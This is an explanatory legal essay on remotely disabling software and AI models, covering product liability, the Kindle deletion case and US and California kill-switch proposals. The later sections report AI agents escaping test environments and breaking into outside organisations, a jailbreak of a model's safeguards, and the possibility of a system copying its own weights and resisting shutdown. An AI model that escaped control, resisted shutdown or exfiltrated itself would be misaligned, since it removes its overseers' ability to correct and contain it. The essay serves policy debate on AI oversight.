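A French bank leased batteries to electric car drivers. Its standard terms let it remotely stop a battery from recharging after it had ended the lease for good cause without notice. A consumer association sued, and in October 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the clause was invalid, at least towards consumers (case XII ZR 89/21, reported in the law firm Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice*).

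The clause put drivers at an unreasonable disadvantage because the bank could act first and leave them to go to court. A driver who thought the bank had ended the lease wrongly would have to sue to get the battery working again, and until then she couldn't use the car, which she had bought or leased separately. Kainer and Halkenhäuser, who turned the dispute into an exercise for law students, use a clause that gives the driver 14 days' notice. This gives her time to find a lawyer, but she still has to sue.

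The bank wanted to enforce a contract, so the court didn't have to decide whether the battery could be blocked if it might catch fire. A clause that allowed blocking only for serious and immediate dangers would have a better chance of being upheld, because people could die while the provider waited for a judgment. The provider would still have to limit the damage caused by blocking. Blocking a letter-writing assistant does less damage than blocking the battery, because the family can still use their computer but the car won't run.

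### The deleted novel

In July 2009 Amazon discovered that it had been selling unauthorised digital copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm*. It deleted them from customers' Kindle e-readers and refunded the price. Justin Gawronski, a high-school student, had taken notes on *1984* for his studies. According to the complaint quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Highlights from the ‘1984’ lawsuit against Amazon* (2009), he still had the notes, but a note such as "remember this paragraph for your thesis" was useless without the paragraph. A company that has written and tested hundreds of prompts for one model could suffer a similar loss if the provider deleted that model.

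Amazon had a legal reason to stop selling the books, but that didn't clearly entitle it to remove copies it had already sold. InformationWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Deletion Lawsuit For $150,000* reports that the company licensed the books to customers and reserved the right to alter the service, but that lawyers doubted whether these terms covered deletion. The digital rights group EFF thought Amazon appeared to have broken its own terms. The company's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called its solution "stupid" and "thoughtless".

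The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the deletion was lawful. Amazon paid $150,000 in lawyers' fees. SlashGear's *Amazon 1984 ebook case settled* quotes part of Amazon's new policy, which covers devices that customers bought and use in the United States. The policy lets Amazon delete or change a work if the user consents, asks for a refund or fails to pay, or if a court or regulator orders it.

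The policy also has a safety exception. According to *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* (2009), Amazon may act when reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or the network, for example by removing harmful code. A similar clause would let a provider close the hole in the letter-writing assistant. It might not cover the pharmacy assistant, because wrong doses endanger patients, who are neither the provider's customers nor part of its network. A provider that wants to rely on such a clause should therefore word it to cover danger to other people.

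### Disabling software in the United States

In American law, the legality of remote disabling depends heavily on the contract. In American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement, which a federal appeals court decided in 1992, a supplier had remotely deactivated software used by farm-equipment dealers who had stopped paying. The courts accepted this because the contracts allowed it.

Without such a term, a supplier may face claims like those against Amazon. MTLR's *Gawronski v. Amazon* lists breach of contract, unfair competition, interference with the customer's property, and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The parties settled, so the lawsuit doesn't show which claims would have succeeded.

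Creditors have a separate right under section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. If a borrower defaults on a loan secured on equipment, the creditor can disable the equipment without going to court, provided this doesn't cause a breach of the peace. A provider can't use this right against pharmacies that have paid their bills.

Another model law, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, originally gave software suppliers a similar power. A supplier could disable a program after cancelling the licence if the customer had separately agreed to this and received 15 days' notice, unless the supplier had reason to know that disabling it would seriously harm public health or safety. The 2002 version banned the practice altogether. Only Virginia and Maryland had adopted the Act, so neither version became a national rule.

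In the United States, safety can count for or against disabling a copy. The pharmacy assistant's provider should have a contract term that covers dangerous faults as well as unpaid bills.

### Who pays for the injury

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, will govern many claims over software that injures people. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn it into national law, and it applies to products that first reach the market or come into use from that date. The previous directive, which left doubt about what counted as a product, still governs older products.

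The new directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products even if they weren't careless. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024) reproduces recitals confirming that software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. People can claim for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not for discrimination alone, so the women the CV-ranking program put last would have to rely on other laws.

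If the pharmacy assistant gave a patient a wrong dose, a court would have to consider these points:

1. Defect. The patient has to show that the assistant was less safe than the public may expect, though the court can presume this if, for example, the provider withholds evidence. Warnings don't make a dangerous product safe. Publishing a repair doesn't by itself prove that the old version was defective.
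2. Timing. The provider can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the assistant reached the market.
3. Control. The provider loses that defence if the defect comes from its own software or updates, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the assistant safe, while the assistant is within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates, directly or through somebody else.
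4. Refusal. A recital published by the Council of the EU (2024) excludes liability for a missing update if its installation was beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the owner didn't install it.
5. Shared fault. The court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by negligently failing to install an update. The fault of anyone else doesn't reduce what the provider owes the injured person.

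The same recital states that the directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates. That duty has to come from another law, such as the Cyber Resilience Act or, for high-risk systems, Article 20 of the AI Act.

### Three pharmacies that didn't install the repair

Suppose the provider launches the pharmacy assistant in 2027 with a fault that makes it misread decimal commas. In 2028 a drug company doubles the strength of a children's syrup. The assistant still calculates for the old strength, so it recommends twice the correct dose. The provider releases fixes for both faults, but three customers don't install them, and each has a patient who suffers an overdose.

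The first pharmacy bought its copy from a reseller, and nobody offered it the repairs. The second received a clear warning and declined the repairs. The third belongs to a chain that had retrained the model to answer in Catalan and cut it off from the update channel. The table is based on the assumption that this retraining was a substantial modification.

| Pharmacy | Decimal commas, wrong from the first day | Syrup, wrong since 2028 |
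|---|---|---|
| Never offered the repairs | The provider is liable | The provider is probably liable, because it could have supplied the repair through the reseller |
| Declined the repairs | The provider is still liable to the patient | The provider is probably not liable; the patient may have a negligence claim against the pharmacy |
| Runs an altered copy | The provider is probably liable; the chain may be too | The chain is probably liable, unless it proves that its changes didn't affect the faulty part |

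No court has applied these rules yet. The second pharmacy's refusal protects the provider against the syrup claim but not against the claim over decimal commas. The exception for updates that the owner doesn't install covers only defects that consist of a missing update. The comma fault was present when the assistant reached the market, and ordinary testing would have revealed it, so the provider can't argue that the fault arose later or couldn't have been found.

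The patient didn't refuse the repair either. The pharmacy is a third party to her, and its fault doesn't reduce her compensation, though the provider may be able to recover part of it from the pharmacy under national law. If the pharmacist had used the assistant to work out her own dose and injured herself, a court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

The provider can't avoid liability with a button that reads "Decline and accept all risks", because the directive doesn't allow a contract to limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. The provider therefore has a strong financial reason to make refusal rare when the fault was there from the start, even where the law gives the user a right to refuse.

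Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into use counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. The chain can avoid liability for the Catalan copy by proving that the defect is in a part it didn't affect. That is easy to prove when someone has replaced the screen of a medical monitor, but harder after retraining, which can change numbers throughout a model. The chain would have to show that retraining didn't affect how the model handles commas. Running the same test questions on the original and the Catalan version would help, if someone had kept the original.

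### Free software outside commercial activity

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a student publishes a pharmacy model on Hugging Face as a hobby, and a patient is injured because it misreads commas, the patient can't claim against the student under the directive. The patient can claim against a manufacturer that builds the model into its pharmacy tills, even though only the student may know how to repair the model.

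As under the AI Act, a company that gives away a model to win customers for its paid services may still be acting commercially. Under the recitals that EU Monitor reproduces, software also counts as commercial if the supplier provides it in exchange for personal data and uses that data for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or ability to work with other programs.

The directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software", from the definition of a product. A company that publishes only weights could also argue in its defence that they are information, because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it. A patient's lawyer would reply that the numbers determine what the finished system does, and that the recitals name AI systems as software. The directive doesn't mention weights,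 so courts will have to decide.

### Whether remote control increases liability

An update channel can make a provider liable for faults that arise after the sale, but it also lets the provider prevent injuries. Suppose a fault would injure 20 patients a year, spread evenly across 10,000 copies, and an update channel corrects 95 per cent of the copies before anyone gets hurt. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that a provider without a channel cannot supply updates any other way.

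| Fault | No way to supply updates | With an update channel |
|---|---|---|
| There from the first day | 20 people injured; provider liable to 20 | 1 person injured; provider liable to 1 |
| Arose later | 20 people injured; provider liable to none | 1 person injured; provider liable to 1 at most |

For faults present from the start, the channel saves the provider money. For later faults, the provider would pay less without a channel, though 19 more people would be injured each year. This is an unfortunate incentive, but the provider may struggle to benefit from it. The Cyber Resilience Act will require many products to support security updates. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question. A provider that can still post corrected weights on a download page may also be able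 to "supply" updates, and so remain in control, even if it can't install anything on a user's machine.

The power to force an update creates a further liability risk for the provider. The provider isn't liable for a missing update if installation was beyond its control. But if it could have installed the syrup repair despite the pharmacist's refusal, the patient's lawyer can argue that installation was within its control. The provider could reply that it had no legal right to override her refusal. That reply would be strong where the law guarantees an opt-out, but weak if the provider's own contract allowed it to force urgent safety updates and it chose not to.

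A provider is also liable for damage it causes by controlling a system remotely. If a hurried update introduces a new dosing error, the provider can't defend itself by pointing out that the original version was safe. A large enough change can also make the system count as a new product, which restarts the ten-year period in which people can normally claim. Ordinary repairs don't restart it.

A licence lease or key server may also make the provider liable. The directive treats a digital service as a component if the product can't perform one of its functions without it, which seems to cover a server that renews permission to run. If that server fails and the assistant stops while a pharmacist is checking a child's dose, the provider may be liable for the resulting injury. Under one of the directive's recitals, a product may also be defective if it fails to stay safe when it loses its internet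 connection. A provider that builds in a lease therefore has a financial reason to make sure an expired copy stops safely.

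## United States shutdown proposals and downloaded models

A provider with a remote switch usually decides for itself when to use it. Some lawmakers in the United States want to require such a switch for the most powerful models and let the government order its use. None of their proposals has become law, and the proposals differ in what they would require of a developer whose model people have already downloaded.

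### SB 1047 and the models a developer controls

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down promptly. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive adaptations of them.

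The bill defined "full shutdown" as halting a model's training, along with any copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. Even an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. A full shutdown would therefore have included a copy on the developer's own servers but would not have required an identical copy on a university's computer to stop running.

The shutdown duty was limited to models under the developer's control because critics feared that earlier drafts would end open release. A developer that had to be able to stop every copy of a model could never let anyone download it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the duty didn't apply to models that had left the developer's control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if somebody might later delete it.

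The bill still put conditions on open releases, which developers had to meet before publishing a model, while they could still act. A developer could not publish a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or comparable harm, and had to test what people might do with the model after modifying it. If a week of retraining could make the model give advice on weapons, the developer couldn't have relied on a filter shipped with the weights.

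The bill didn't define "controlled", which would have mattered for copies with a technical lock. A provider that runs a key server can't enter a customer's computer, but it can stop the copy there from restarting. If a court had counted that as control, a developer that built in a lock would have had a duty that a developer of freely downloadable weights didn't.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous.

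### The order that switched off two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whose access the order didn't restrict.

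Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it was. According to Rozenshtein, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

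According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Fable 5 was unavailable to the public for 18 days. If Anthropic had published the weights, a company in Lyon that had already downloaded them could have kept using the model throughout, with or without the safeguards.

An attested key server wouldn't have helped Anthropic separate foreigners from Americans either, because attestation shows which software a computer is running but not who is using it. If an Ohio hospital employed a French radiologist, Anthropic would have had to withhold the key from the whole hospital or trust the hospital to keep her from using the model.

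The US government has a stronger legal basis for stopping a company from sending weights abroad than for stopping foreigners from using a hosted model. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. The law has not traditionally treated foreigners' use of software on American servers as an export, though in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend it to such use. But the government has to act before the weights leave the country, and US export rules generally don't apply to technology that is already public.

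### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to give the government clearer powers. They introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face. Lieu's press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), says that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law".

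Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce answers
- end users' access to the system
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident or breaks the law or the terms of service
- shut the system down

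The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", which closely resembles the options O'Brien and colleagues described in 2023. A company could not take any of the four required steps on a downloaded copy unless it had built a lock into the system.

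The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. A system could therefore stop being covered as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell by 40 per cent, $150 million worth of computing would cost $90 million. SB 1047 avoided this problem by using the prices at the start of training.

To be covered, a company must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. On a strict reading, a model launched in March 2027 would be exempt until 2028, because it earned nothing in 2026. That would be an odd result for a law about the newest and most powerful systems. The department could avoid it by treating successive versions of a model as one technology.

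**Emergency orders.** The department could order any of the four steps if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. This could happen, for example, if a system interfered with a shutdown instruction, pursued a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, or unintentionally killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million of damage. The company would have to preserve the weights and the system's records, notify users as far as practical, and confirm that it had carried out the order.

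Under the bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider a shutdown order, but the system must stay off in the meantime. If the department doesn't reply within five days of the request, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, so a company that earned $500 million from the system could owe all of it after 25 days. For other violations, the maximum is $2 million a day. The department can impose either penalty only after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard.

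Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the problem behind the June order, but it might not have applied to either. The bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. A government lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agent left its controlled environment. In June, the government feared that people might misuse Fable 5, but the bill mostly covers incidents in which a system acts against its developer's or operator's wishes, and it allows an order only after an incident has occurred.

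### Which companies the bill would cover

The bill applies to a company only if it operates the system and offers it through a "programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". The table shows how this rule works for five invented companies. The first four use models that cost $300 million to train.

| Company | Would the bill cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $2 billion a year from hosting its own model | Yes | It meets every condition |
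| Publishes its model for free download and hosts nothing | Apparently not | It gives people a file, not access to a running system, and may earn nothing from it |
| Earns $600 million a year from hosting somebody else's published model | Yes | It doesn't have to be the developer |
| Earns $400 million a year from hosting the same published model | No | Its revenue is too low |
| Sells the pharmacy assistant | No | The model cost far too little to train |

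The use of "hosted service" alongside "programmatic interface" suggests that the drafters meant access to a system running on somebody else's computers, which a company that only publishes weights doesn't offer. One could still argue that a download site is a programmatic interface, since programs fetch weights from it automatically.

The department could still change this, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and consider how developers make their weights available when it does. It might include developers that publish weights, or explicitly exclude them. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, which would protect most university projects.

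The bill is less clear about a company that hosts a model and also publishes its weights. The hosted service could bring the company under the law, which would then require it to be able to shut down "such technology". Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't limit this duty to copies the company controls. Read literally, it would require the company to be able to stop copies on other people's computers. The company can't do that, so it could comply only by not publishing the weights.

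A similar problem arises on closed networks. The bill has no military exemption, so on the same literal reading it would require Anthropic to build the kill switch that the Defense Department had feared. The simplest solution would be to add SB 1047's limit to the bill or the department's rules.

### The bill's progress

The bill is still before the House Homeland Security Committee and has not had a vote. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that tracks the bill, listed 12 cosponsors in October, ten Democrats and two Republicans. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the "lame duck" session, the weeks before newly elected members take their seats in January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a better position to push for it then, because House Democrats have elected him chair of their caucus and will hold the majority.

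### California's second attempt

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways of requiring an AI kill switch, an idea he had previously vetoed, along with outside evaluation of models and wider reporting of incidents. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The order itself didn't require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

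The state published its recommendations on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them in three points:

- The state should set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more incidents and have verified procedures to shut down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
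- The state should be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

None of these three points mentions open-weight models or distinguishes hosted copies from downloaded ones. The second refers to companies shutting down "their models", which could include models a company has published and no longer controls.

According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), California's power would apply when companies refuse to contain a dangerous system. That condition suits hosted models, because a company must be able to contain a system before it can refuse to do so. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut down their models. If this includes downloaded copies, no developer of an ordinary open-weight model could meet the requirement, and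 California would reopen the dispute over SB 1047.

California legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, might restrict what they can do. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws. Shutdown orders aren't among the three subjects, but California's plan depends on audits and reports to identify emergencies.

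### Objections to a government switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The June order shows why it matters who would use it. Rasser reports that Amazon's chief executive took his researchers' findings to the Treasury Secretary, and that the order followed within about a day. The Defense Department was already in a bitter public dispute with Anthropic. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect that personal animosity played a part, though he doesn't claim that the order was retaliation.

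Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process". His bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, requires consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and lets a court review the order. This is an improvement on an unpublished letter under export law. But the Secretary belongs to the same administration as the officials who acted in June, so the bill wouldn't do much to keep politics out of the decision. Rasser would give the decision to an independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms.

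Anthropic said the letter it received didn't give details of the security concern, and it is unclear whether anyone outside Amazon had checked the findings. Rasser proposes an emergency review within 72 hours, followed by a temporary order. The agency would then have 30 days to obtain independent confirmation and explain its decision in writing. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

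Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the department wouldn't need independent confirmation, and its orders would have no expiry date and would stay in force if it said nothing. The risk that an official's missed deadline could bring a dangerous system back online is a fair reason to keep the system off for the first few days, when little is known, but a much weaker reason to keep it off for months without an explanation.

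A shutdown also affects customers who have done nothing wrong. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued over the June order and told the court that losing access threatened its survival. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that Lieu's bill will raise similar worries among businesses. The bill directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, and lists moving an operation to a backup system among its milder measures. It doesn't guarantee a small legal company a warning or a backup.

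Rasser wants the response to be proportionate to the problem. He suggests a repair and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. With these options, the government might have had Anthropic repair Fable 5's safeguards while most customers kept using it. Lieu's bill also requires orders to be proportionate.

A person who took over a shutdown mechanism, or convincingly forged a government order, could shut down AI systems as sabotage. This adds little danger for hosted models, because the companies hosting them can already turn off their own servers, though staff would need a reliable way to check that an order was genuine. The danger would be much greater if the law required a shutdown switch in every downloaded copy, including those in hospitals and power companies that had chosen local deployment to avoid such a switch.

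Supporters of the bill argue that a reliable shutdown switch would make people more willing to use AI. In the press release from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the switch to a car's brakes, without which nobody would drive fast. The comparison works better for a stop button that the customer controls, because a driver would feel less confident if an official in Washington could also brake every car of the same model.

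The press release also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. That is strong support for the general idea, but it doesn't settle who should order a shutdown or whether the requirement should cover downloaded models.

### Whether leaving out downloads leaves a gap

Developers who had already published weights could not comply with a law that required them to shut down every downloaded copy. For future models, the law would amount to a ban on ordinary open release. Lawmakers may decide that some models are dangerous enough to justify such a ban, despite the benefits of open weights for privacy, research and independent repair. But they should then debate it as a ban and decide which models it covers, rather than impose it through the definition of "shut down".

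If shutdown proposals leave out downloaded models, the government can order a company to stop a hosted model, but an attacker can switch to a downloaded one if it works equally well. Anthropic's claim that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 illustrates the problem, although the model it named, GPT-5.5, belongs to OpenAI. An order to the developer also couldn't stop a system that had copied its own weights to outside servers and was running there, even though the AI Kill Switch Act counts a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control.

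The exemption could also give developers a reason to publish a model's weights instead of hosting it. A company that earns $500 million a year from hosting seems unlikely to do this, since it would lose much of that income to competitors running the same model. The exemption might matter more to a developer that makes its money elsewhere, such as a chip maker that publishes models to sell more chips.

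Part of the gap comes from the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold, not from technical limits. If ten companies each earned $400 million a year from hosting the same published model, the Act would cover none of them, even though together they would earn $4 billion and each could turn off its own service within minutes. Congress could close this part of the gap by lowering the threshold for hosts or by counting all the revenue from one model together. Neither change would require the developer to have any power over the downloaded files.

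To control copies on private computers, a law has to act before the model is released or regulate something other than the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to test, before release, what people could do with modified copies. Operating licences for chips could limit some large users after release. Neither measure would have helped the village pharmacist, whose small model falls far below every threshold in these bills.
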